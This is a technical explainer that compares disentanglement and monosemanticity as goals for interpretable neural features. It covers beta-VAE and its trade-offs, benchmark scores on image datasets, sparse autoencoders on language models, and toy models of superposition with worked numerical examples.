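# Disentanglement and monosemanticity as goals for interpretable neural features

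## What the two goals ask of a feature

Disentanglement and monosemanticity are two goals for the internal code of a neural network, and under both, each part of the code should mean one thing. Disentanglement comes from research on learning useful descriptions of data. Its ideal is a short list of numbers in which one number gives an object's colour, another its size, and so on. Monosemanticity comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. It has led researchers to very long lists in which each number tracks one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all the numbers are zero at any moment. The goals are similar enough that papers often use one word for both, but they rest on different assumptions about the data, and a code can meet one without meeting the other.

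### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which is a representation, or code, of the input. A list of *n* numbers is a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. A neuron is a coordinate to which the network applies a simple nonlinear function, its activation function, separately from the other coordinates. One common activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero.

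A feature is a proposed unit of meaning in the code. It may be a single coordinate or a direction, which is a weighted combination of coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and values x₁ and x₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, with another term for each additional feature. The values may depend nonlinearly on the input, but the activations must be a linear function of the values.

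Suppose a code has two coordinates, with brightness along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and size along (0.8, −0.6). A brightness of 2 and a size of 1 then produce the activations 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1). Neither direction lies along an axis, so each coordinate mixes brightness with size. Both values can still be recovered exactly because the directions are perpendicular. Brightness is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and size is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. Aligning the axes with the two directions would give a code with one meaning per coordinate.

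In some layers the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If one multiplied every embedding by a random invertible matrix and undid the change in the weights that follow, the coordinates would all be different but the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. The axes then form a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons, though they often do not.

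A feature might represent a factor of variation or a concept. A factor of variation is a quantity that a researcher assumes helped generate the data, such as the lamp's position in a photographed room. A concept is any property of inputs that a person can name, whether or not it helped generate them. Sarcasm is a concept, but few people would list it among the quantities that generate English text.

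Neuroscientists had already asked how much a single unit should stand for. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen stimuli, four shapes in four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each stimulus, such as a red triangle. A code can be "distributed" in two senses. It can use eight neurons, four for shape and four for colour, or it can number the stimuli in binary with only four neurons, each of which helps describe many stimuli and need not mean anything by itself. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls the first composition and the second superposition. Disentanglement and monosemanticity both favour composition.

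### Where the goals came from

Later work usually traces disentanglement to Bengio, Courville and Vincent's *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how networks learn to describe data. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) finds the idea earlier, in a 1992 paper by Schmidhuber, and the word in a 2009 work by Bengio.

Bengio and colleagues noted that light sources, shapes and materials all contribute to every pixel of an image, and that a shadow falling across an object can look like an edge. One response was to train invariant features, which ignore whatever does not matter for the task, such as lighting. The group objected that it is hard to tell in advance what will matter, especially when the same features have to serve several tasks. They recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information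 as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) explains how this would help with new tasks. A new task probably depends on one or a few factors, and a learner could pick those out of a disentangled code with a simple linear rule that uses only a few of its elements.

They left open how to turn this goal into a training objective. Their list of reasonable assumptions about the world includes sparsity, the idea that only a small fraction of the possible factors is relevant to any one observation, and they did not limit the code to a handful of numbers that are always informative. The idea of a few dense factors came later, with models such as beta-VAE, which learns a short code by compressing images and rebuilding them.

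*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) describes the ideal representation of face pictures as one with separate dimensions for face size, hairstyle, eye colour and expression. According to Higgins and colleagues, researchers agree that each dimension should carry no more than one factor (modularity) but disagree on whether one factor may occupy several dimensions (compactness).

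The other goal, monosemanticity, came from efforts to understand networks that were already trained. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many responded to a clear subject, such as curves at a certain angle. But neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle visual element, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it strongly excites the neuron. The resulting images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic and their opposite "pure", though the usual term for the opposite is now monosemantic.

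Their complaint was practical, because they hoped to explain the network by following the weights from one neuron to the next. A weight between two neurons is easy to interpret if each has one meaning. For example, a weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron can show that wheels count as evidence for a car. If each neuron has five meanings, the same weight amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

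A neuron can have several triggers without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right, and Olah and colleagues treat these as detectors of one thing. Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic because its triggers are unrelated, but a person has to judge whether triggers are related. This makes the definition more subjective than in the disentanglement literature, where a list of factors can settle the question if one is available.

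Olah and colleagues also found a hint of how the mixing arises in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. They wrote that resolving polysemantic neurons is essentially the problem of the disentangling literature, except that researchers there tend to study known features in generative models (networks that produce data such as images).

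### Six factors, or millions of concepts

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), or Shapes3D, is a set of computer-made images with known features, published for testing disentanglement methods. A program drew each image from six factors: floor hue, wall hue and object hue with ten values each, scale with eight, shape with four and orientation with fifteen. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images and guarantees that the factors are independent. Six numbers completely describe any image in the set. These features are dense, meaning that each one is informative for every image.

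For text there is no such list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few active features out of a large set. They trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (a word or a piece of one), which for the largest SAE is less than one feature in 100,000. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and they had no estimate of the total.

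The total number of features might be enormous. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including the researchers themselves, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. A feature for such a person would be zero on almost all of the model's input. There may be a great many such features that matter collectively, even though each is unimportant alone.

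Researchers also don't choose the concepts beforehand. They train an SAE without labels, look at the text on which a feature is most active, and then propose a name for it, often with another language model's help. Choosing concepts first can lead researchers to look for the wrong ones, as Templeton and colleagues illustrate with Othello-GPT, a network for the board game Othello. Researchers initially assumed that its features would mark squares as holding a black or a white piece, but the network turned out to represent whether a piece belonged to the current player or to the opponent.

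Shapes3D itself allows both kinds of description, so the difference is not only in the data. One could replace the six numbers with 57 yes-or-no features, one for each possible value, such as a particular object hue, floor hue or shape. Exactly six of them are on in any image. Each feature tracks a single concept, so the code is perfectly monosemantic. But object hue now takes up ten features, so a researcher who wants one coordinate per factor would reject the code. The original six-number code satisfies that researcher. Each of its coordinates also follows a single property, so one can fairly call it monosemantic too, but it has no feature for any particular hue.

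What researchers usually assume under each goal comes out as follows.

| | Disentanglement | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of meaning | A factor of variation, such as object hue | A concept, such as a particular bridge |
| Number of features | No more than the code has dimensions | Many more than the activation space has dimensions |
| Values | Dense: informative on nearly every input | Sparse: zero on most inputs |
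| Who names the features, and when | The makers of the dataset, in advance | Researchers or a labelling model, after finding them |
| Where the code comes from | Training builds it into the model | A separate tool extracts it from a finished model |

Templeton and colleagues write that disentanglement researchers generally imagine no more features than dimensions, whereas dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, is based on the idea that there are more. This difference matters because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions. With two features in two dimensions, as in the example of brightness and size, rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis. With three features in two dimensions, no choice of axes can do this, so any method has to use more directions than the space has dimensions. Mathematicians call such a set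 of directions overcomplete.

Elhage and colleagues argue that the codes disentanglement researchers work on have no privileged basis by default, so the task is to impose one during training. Neurons already have a privileged basis, and many of them line up with features. Superposition is the proposed explanation for why others don't. They suspect that superposition also occurs in generative models and may be a major reason why disentangling them is hard, though they had not investigated this.

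The table describes common practice, and most of its rows have exceptions. Since about 2016, many disentanglement methods have trained without labels for the factors, which researchers use only to score the result. Monosemantic features can also come from training the network itself, without a separate tool. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition in their toy networks by adding a penalty on the activations during training, though this increased the error.

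### One word for both

Many papers ignore these differences. In their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) place SAEs under the heading "representation disentanglement" and define disentanglement as the conversion of a polysemantic signal into a monosemantic component. This usage has some support, since Templeton and colleagues also regard dictionary learning as part of a broader literature on disentanglement. But it hides the differences between the two goals. By the survey's definition, the 57-feature code for Shapes3D is disentangled, and so is any SAE whose features each track one concept, even if a single factor is spread across thousands of them. Higgins and colleagues mention another sense, in which disentangling means separating out irrelevant information and discarding it, which is nearly the opposite of what Bengio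 and colleagues wanted.

From here on, disentanglement means only the goal of a code in which each coordinate carries one factor of variation. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept. Even if every feature in an SAE is monosemantic, the features together may not form a disentangled code. Checking whether they do requires a list of factors to compare them with, which Shapes3D has and ordinary text does not.

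## The disentangled code of few dense factors

Most methods for learning a disentangled code train a network to compress each image into about ten numbers and rebuild the image from them. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced the best known of these methods, beta-VAE, in 2017. It modifies the earlier variational autoencoder (VAE) and trains on images without labels for the factors.

### Compressing and rebuilding an image

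An encoder network takes an image *x* and outputs two numbers for each latent variable, or latent: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The value of the latent is z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian (bell curve). A decoder network then rebuilds the image from these noisy values. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of the latents for this image. Under the prior p(z), which is the same for every image, the latents are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). For one latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) nats (about 1.44 bits each).

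If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the divergence is zero, and the latent is noise that carries no information about the image. To make the latent informative, the encoder has to move μ away from zero or reduce σ, which increases the penalty. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, for example, the divergence is 2.3 nats. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) treat each latent as a noisy channel and the average divergence as an upper limit on the information it can transmit. β then sets how strongly the training loss penalizes transmitting information. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and beta-VAE usually raises it.

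Burgess and colleagues studied what a network encodes when it can pass on only limited information. They used dSprites, a set of 737,280 images of white hearts, ovals and squares that vary in size, rotation and position. They gave a simplified model the true factors and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, the rebuilt images showed only the shape's position. Size was visible at 7.3 nats, the kind of shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Position came first because an error of a few pixels ruins the reconstruction. They expect a beta-VAE to tend to encode each new factor in a separate latent, since this leaves the latents already in use undisturbed.

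### What a higher β costs

A stronger penalty on information, set by a higher β, makes images blurrier. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that a higher β is linked to worse reconstruction and to latents that are more independent of one another given the image.

Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) measured the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and compactness in *L-VAE*. They scored compactness with the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the most informative latent for each factor with the runner-up. On dSprites, raising β from 1 to 2 doubled the reconstruction error, from 12.46 to 25.04, and raised MIG from 0.11 to 0.30. On MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, the same change raised the error from 11.21 to 15.31 but left MIG at 0.16.

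Whole factors can also be missing from the code. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, a 2023 thesis, describes beta-VAEs with β = 4 that did not encode the rotation of a cube. They reconstructed the cube as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, which is roughly what a cube looks like averaged over its rotations. Burgess and colleagues avoided much of the trade-off by replacing the fixed penalty with a target for the total divergence, which they raised from 0 to 25 nats during training. On a coloured version of dSprites, this gave sharp images and well-separated factors.

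### Traversals and inactive latents

Researchers use a latent traversal to find out what a latent does. They encode an image, change one latent in steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode each version. This range contains 99.7% of values under the prior. If a chair turns and nothing else changes, the latent carries viewing angle. A person can name this factor without labels or knowledge of how the decoder works, because the change is visible and there are only ten latents to look at.

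Higgins and colleagues found separate latents for viewing angle, width and leg style in pictures of chairs, although the dataset labelled only the angle. An ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. But a traversal that is easy to describe may still change several things. One factor they report on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, runs from an elderly man to a younger woman, so it combines age with sex.

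Ten latents are more than a model needs to encode dSprites. If using a latent would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it increases the divergence penalty, the training loss is lowest when that latent stays at μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, and the decoder then ignores it. On coloured dSprites, Burgess and colleagues found one latent each for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three for colour. The other two had almost zero divergence, and traversing them did not change the images. A code can therefore have more latents than there are factors and still be disentangled, because a latent that carries no information cannot mix factors.

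It is less clear how many spare latents a beta-VAE needs. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, compared VAEs with ten latents on five image sets. Setting β to 4 helped on dSprites and Shapes3D, which have five and six factors. On MPI3D, with seven, it cut MIG from 0.085 to 0.049. They concluded that when there are nearly as many factors as latents, the penalty shuts down latents the model needs. But their modularity score also fell on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys with only five factors, so the number of factors can't be the whole explanation.

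### Where the axes come from

Elhage and colleagues regard disentanglement as the task of imposing a privileged basis, and the prior of a VAE shows why. Its independent Gaussians of equal width form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction. Rotating the whole code and having the decoder undo the rotation would change neither the cloud nor the reconstructed images, so neither makes the factors line up with the axes.

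Burgess and colleagues attribute the alignment of beta-VAE's latents with individual factors to the encoder's noise. Suppose that position needs a precise latent with σ = 0.1, while σ = 0.5 is enough for size. With one factor on each axis, the encoder can set the two values separately. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the same noise has a variance of 0.13 on both axes and a correlation of 0.92 between them. The encoder draws the noise for each latent independently, so it cannot produce this correlation. It would have to encode position less precisely, or encode size more precisely than necessary and incur a larger KL penalty.

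This argument does not cover two factors that need equal precision, because the noise is then round and rotation carries no penalty. In the simplified model of Burgess and colleagues, horizontal and vertical position always received equal capacity, so the argument does not explain why latents would follow those two directions rather than the diagonals. Yet Higgins and colleagues found in their tests that the position latents did follow the horizontal and vertical axes. They called such alignment very common but not guaranteed. Locatello and colleagues have proved that unlabelled images alone do not determine the factors, so some built-in preference is necessary in any case.

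Neurons have a privileged basis from the start, so Elhage and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as an anomaly that needs an explanation. A latent that mixes several factors in an ordinary VAE needs no such explanation, because little encourages each latent to represent a single factor.

### Scores on standard image sets

The basic test has changed little. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still trains models with ten latents and no labels. Most papers report the modularity score D, which is 1 if each latent carries information about only one factor. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, give D for several kinds of generative model:

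| Method | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE, a relative of beta-VAE | 0.484 | 0.135 | 0.345 |
| DisCo, based on a generative adversarial network | 0.710 | 0.319 | 0.306 |
| EncDiff, based on a diffusion model | 0.901 | 0.250 | 0.676 |
| EncDiff with dependency sparsity | 0.947 | 0.256 | 0.667 |

Dependency sparsity, their own addition, penalizes how strongly the output depends on each latent, which pushes unneeded links to zero. It brings the score on Shapes3D close to perfect, but no method does well on Cars3D. Cars3D has only three factors: elevation, viewing direction and car identity, which takes 183 values. The cars have no natural order, which may be part of the difficulty.

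Other recent methods give each factor a vector instead of a single number. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a D of 0.710 on MPI3D-toy, a version of MPI3D. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) describes a method that combines each vector with a fixed random label and adds up the results. It reports a D of 0.88 on Shapes3D, against 0.64 for beta-VAE. However, Roy and colleagues measured 0.805 for beta-VAE on the same images. Comparing scores across papers is risky when two tests of the same method differ this much.

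Rankings also depend on the metric. *From Core to Detail* (2026) introduces a method that scores highest on Shapes3D by D, with 0.52 against 0.42 for the best VAE, but falls behind three VAEs by MIG. The method spreads each hue evenly over two latents, which MIG penalizes heavily. One latent may not be enough because hue is circular, and a number line has to cut the circle somewhere. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found that a beta-VAE also splits hue over two latents, and that traversing either one covers only part of the colour circle. Higgins and colleagues had already found that rotation took two latents, which seemed to hold the sine and cosine of the angle.

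Gupta and colleagues also show that a good overall score can hide failures. They trained a beta-VAE with β = 10 on dSprites. Over all five factors, it scored 0.71 to 0.82 on InfoM, a measure of modularity, and 0.82 to 0.88 on InfoC, a measure of compactness, depending on how they grouped the values. They also tested it on images in which only two factors varied. For size and shape, InfoM fell to between 0.02 and 0.29. For size and rotation, the only active latent encoded size, so no latent encoded rotation. Such a loss may not lower InfoM, because InfoM measures how pure the active latents are, and a missing factor doesn't make them less pure.

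The pair scores are rough because only 18 images vary in size and shape alone, and 240 in size and rotation, so Gupta and colleagues rely on the pattern rather than the exact values. One overall score, InfoE, did indicate a problem. It measures how well a linear model can predict the factors from the whole code, and it was only 0.59 or 0.39, depending on the type of prediction.

### Properties that are nearly always absent

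The factors in these image sets are all dense. Zheng and colleagues found that a penalty pushing the latents themselves toward zero usually helped less than dependency sparsity, and they connect this with doubts about sparse autoencoders. But there is little reason for a code for dense factors to be sparse, so the result is weak evidence about data in which most properties are absent most of the time.

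Suppose inputs have 10,000 independent yes-or-no properties, each present in one input out of 1,000. An input then has ten of them on average, and the code has to convey which ones. If the code has ten latents that each follow one property, it leaves out the other 9,990. All ten of the properties it follows are absent from about 99% of inputs (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99), so it cannot tell those inputs apart.

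The ten latents could instead describe all the properties together. Specifying which properties are present takes about 79 nats per input, or 7.9 per latent. By comparison, Burgess and colleagues allowed 25 nats in total for dSprites and 50 for celebrity faces. The latents could hold 79 nats if their values were extremely precise, but each latent would then depend on a thousand or more unrelated properties, and traversing one would not produce a change that anyone could name.

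Adding latents is not an easy solution, because only inactive latents avoid a penalty, and for rare properties the penalty per occurrence is large. A latent that reliably signals a property present in one input in a thousand needs at least 0.0079 nats averaged over all inputs, or 7.9 nats for each input that has the property. For a property present in half of all inputs, the minimum is 1.4 nats for each input that has it. With β = 4, the rare property is worth encoding only if doing so raises the log-probability of the images that contain it by about 32 nats on average, compared with 5.5 for the common one. A rare property that changes many pixels could meet this threshold, but one that changes only a few would be lost, like the rotation of the cube. In the design of Velasquez Olivera and colleagues, all the factors also share one vector of *d* numbers, which can carry only about *d*/2 nats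 however many factors are added.

The Gaussian prior is a poor match for such a property. It describes a quantity that varies smoothly around zero, with about a third of its values more than one standard deviation away, whereas the property is exactly zero in 999 inputs out of 1,000. For the latent to follow the prior overall, inputs without the property must fill almost the entire bell curve, and those with it must fall in the top thousandth, above 3.09. The latent then takes a different value on every input, but nearly all of the variation is noise. A traversal from −3 to 3 would miss the property. The latent would also be easy to mistake for an inactive one, because its average divergence is 0.008 nats.

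The CelebA results of Higgins and colleagues are weak evidence of this. InfoGAN, a rival method, sometimes isolated the presence of sunglasses, which beta-VAE did not separate precisely. The InfoGAN latents in that comparison were categorical, with ten options, which suits a yes-or-no property better than a Gaussian does. The evidence is weak because the two methods differ in many other ways.

Elhage and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian prior might even encourage superposition. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent sparse variables looks more Gaussian than any one of them, so a latent that combines many rare properties can fit the prior better than a latent devoted to one.

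## Storing more features than dimensions

Ten latents are too few to give each of 10,000 rare properties its own latent. But a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap and only a few features are active at once, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on invented features to find out when superposition occurs.

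### A network that has to compress its features

Each input to their toy model is a list x of n feature values. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reads the features back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space. To compute x′ᵢ, its estimate of the feature's value xᵢ, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. The researchers had invented the features, so they could inspect W to see which ones the network had kept.

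One experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU version did the same when the features were dense (S = 0), but stored more features as sparsity (S) rose. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, the sharing spread to the most important features and the arrangements became more complicated. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

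The smallest case shows why the ReLU matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, store two yes-or-no features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is on, h = 1, so ReLU(h) gives 1 for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) gives 0 for feature 2. The method fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both are read as off. If each is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing only feature 1 and always reading feature 2 as off gives an error of *p*, so storing both is more accurate whenever *p* is below one half.

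A linear readout cannot benefit from rarity in this way. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear prediction of either feature explains only half of that feature's variance, for any *p*.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a similar problem and varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features. The extra feature was either not represented, represented alone in the dimension, or stored in the opposite direction from the other feature. The networks switched abruptly between these outcomes as sparsity and importance varied.

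### Five features in two dimensions

When networks had two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the best ones arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon. To check by hand how such a network recovers the features, suppose adjacent directions are 72 degrees apart, each direction has a squared length of 1.447, and every bias is −0.447.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then h = W₁. The dot product of h with W₁ is 1.447, and the bias reduces this to 1. Features 2 and 5 are the neighbours of feature 1, and their dot products with h are 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, which the bias reduces to 0. Features 3 and 4 are 144 degrees away, so their dot products are −1.171, and the ReLU sets the negative results to 0. The network therefore recovers all five feature values from two numbers, but the result is exact only when the active feature has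 a value of 1. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as 0.

When features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, the sum of their directions points along W₂, which lies between them. The output for feature 2 is 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447. For feature 1, the sum is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes 0, and the same happens for feature 3. The output therefore contains only feature 2, which was not active. The error is smaller when two neighbouring features are active together. With features 1 and 2, both outputs are 1.447 instead of 1, but they are the right features.

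The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over all five features, assuming each is on or off independently of the others. The alternative stores two features exactly and replaces the other three with their average values.

| Chance that a feature is active | Pentagon | Two features stored, three dropped |
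|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.143 |
| 1% | 0.0013 | 0.030 |

Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature is active, which happens with probability *p*. The pentagon causes errors only when two or more features are active at once, and the probability of that is roughly proportional to *p*². When *p* is 1%, the pentagon's error is about 23 times smaller than the error from dropping features.

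Rotating the axes can separate brightness from size if their directions are perpendicular, but neither rotating nor skewing the axes can separate these five features. Any linear coordinate on a plane is zero along only one line through the origin. No two of the five directions lie on the same line, so every coordinate responds to at least four features. Separating all five requires five readout directions, each with a threshold that removes the interference. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such a set.

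### How many features fit

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a sparse list from a small number of measurements. If at most k of n features are active at once, recovering every such list from m linear measurements requires

m = Ω(k log(n/k)).

The symbol Ω means that m, the number of dimensions, must grow at least this fast, up to a constant factor. This limits how many features a layer with a given number of dimensions can store and accurately recover.

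For a fixed k, the limit on n grows exponentially with m. But in the toy model, adding features also increases the number that are active together, since k is about (1 − S)n. Elhage and colleagues substitute this into the formula and get m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)). The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the limit per dimension is higher when features are rarer. It is about 22 times higher if each feature is active once in 1,000 inputs instead of once in 20.

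The formula multiplies the expected number of active features by the information needed to specify each one. For the 10,000 rare properties in the previous section, this product is 69 of the 79 nats needed to describe an input.

The proof assumes that the network recovers every combination of k features accurately, and that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse lists. A network that makes mistakes on some combinations can store more features. The pentagon, for example, confuses the combination of features 1 and 3 with feature 2 but still has a low average error.

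The limit also applies to the best possible decoder, which may have to solve an optimisation problem for each input. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, compares this with simpler readouts. A single linear map that has to work for every combination needs a width that grows nearly with k². If it may fail on a small fraction of cases, randomly chosen directions are enough, and the width need only grow with k log n. Vompa's formula without noise is

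m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in any feature and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For 10,000 features with ten active at once, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 1,160 dimensions. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell a feature that is on from one that is off. So a layer of quite ordinary width could keep track of all 10,000 properties.

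### Mixed neurons without superposition

If a layer stores features as directions and has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored on separate neurons. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions stay perpendicular, so the features remain separable, like brightness and size in the earlier example. The researchers therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by how neurons respond.

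A ReLU layer has a privileged basis, which discourages such rotations, but its neurons can still look polysemantic for other reasons, including the calculation the network performs. For example, a network can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)², with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every one of these neurons responded to both, although there are only two quantities to represent.

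Training can also mix features by accident, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists as a separate cause. Random starting weights may connect two features to one neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections even if other neurons are free.

Correlation between features is another possible cause. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on three pairs of features, where both features in a pair were always active together. When the features were sparse, the network stored all six in separate directions. As they became denser, it merged each pair into one direction that represented their sum. The CelebA latent that combined age with sex may be an example of this, although nobody has shown that it is.

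In other toy networks, superposition clearly caused polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer so that it had neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, and more neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser. Some networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Another network calculated the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, so superposition can support computation as well as storage.

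Superposition is harder to establish in language models, because nobody has a list of their features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It adds that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so its success does not show that these models use superposition.

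Some neurons that appear to mix features can be explained without superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that are active for two senses of the same word, such as "bank". Most of these neurons encode the written word and do not distinguish its senses. The usual measures count all of them as evidence of superposition, but superposition is needed to explain only the small remainder.

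Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a language model whose own neurons had clear meanings, using simple children's stories as training data. Each of its five layers had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could be on at a time. To measure clarity, another language model described what each neuron responded to, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, where chance was 50%. For a conventional model that predicted text equally well, they were right 61% of the time.

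The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. Because the features were known beforehand, this is good evidence that compressing sparse features makes neurons polysemantic in a model of real text. It does not show that ordinary models become polysemantic in the same way.

Another of their comparisons suggests that a shortage of neurons is not the full explanation. A conventional model with the same 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 67%, so adding neurons helped much less than forcing them to be sparse. But the wider conventional model predicted text better than the sparse one, so it may have had more features to represent.

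### The conjecture about generative models

Superposition may make disentanglement difficult because it can improve a model's accuracy. If the data have many rare features, a generative model with few latents might reconstruct the data better by storing the features in superposition than by devoting each latent to one feature. Requiring one feature per latent would then make the model less accurate.

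The Gaussian prior could add to this pressure. To fit it well, a latent would have to combine thousands of yes-or-no properties that are each present in one input in 1,000. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is zero for a Gaussian. It is about 995 for one such property, about 1 for an equally weighted sum of 1,000 independent ones, and about 0.1 for a sum of 10,000.

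A model can fit well without its features remaining readable. With n = 10,000 properties and k = 10 active at once, k log(n/k) is about 69, so ten latents are probably far too few for a linear code to distinguish the properties. The conjecture is more plausible for generative models with hundreds of latent dimensions than for the small beta-VAEs in most disentanglement experiments.

The standard image datasets cannot provide much evidence for superposition, because their few dense factors fit into the usual ten latents. In the toy model, dense features do not go into superposition even when they outnumber the dimensions. Rotated axes and missing factors are more likely explanations for poor scores on these datasets.

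Whether a code is in superposition can also depend on what counts as a feature. Suppose a model represents the ten object hues of Shapes3D as ten points on a circle, using two latents for the sine and cosine of the angle. If hue is treated as a single factor, it takes up two latents, so the code fails the test of compactness. The code is in superposition if each hue is a separate feature, because it then stores ten features in two dimensions, with directions 36 degrees apart, closer than in the pentagon. This superposition is successful because an object never has two hues at once, so suitable thresholds can recover every hue exactly.

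Elhage and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and later work bears on it only indirectly. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) uses simulated data, so the hidden variables are known. Autoencoders learned to reconstruct the simulated measurements, and linear regression on their codes then partly recovered the hidden variables, working best for those that directly produced the measurements. For variables further removed from the measurements, recovery seemed to get worse in larger models, even though they reconstructed the data better. The codes therefore held information about variables the autoencoders were not trained to find, but a successful regression does not show that the variables' directions overlap.

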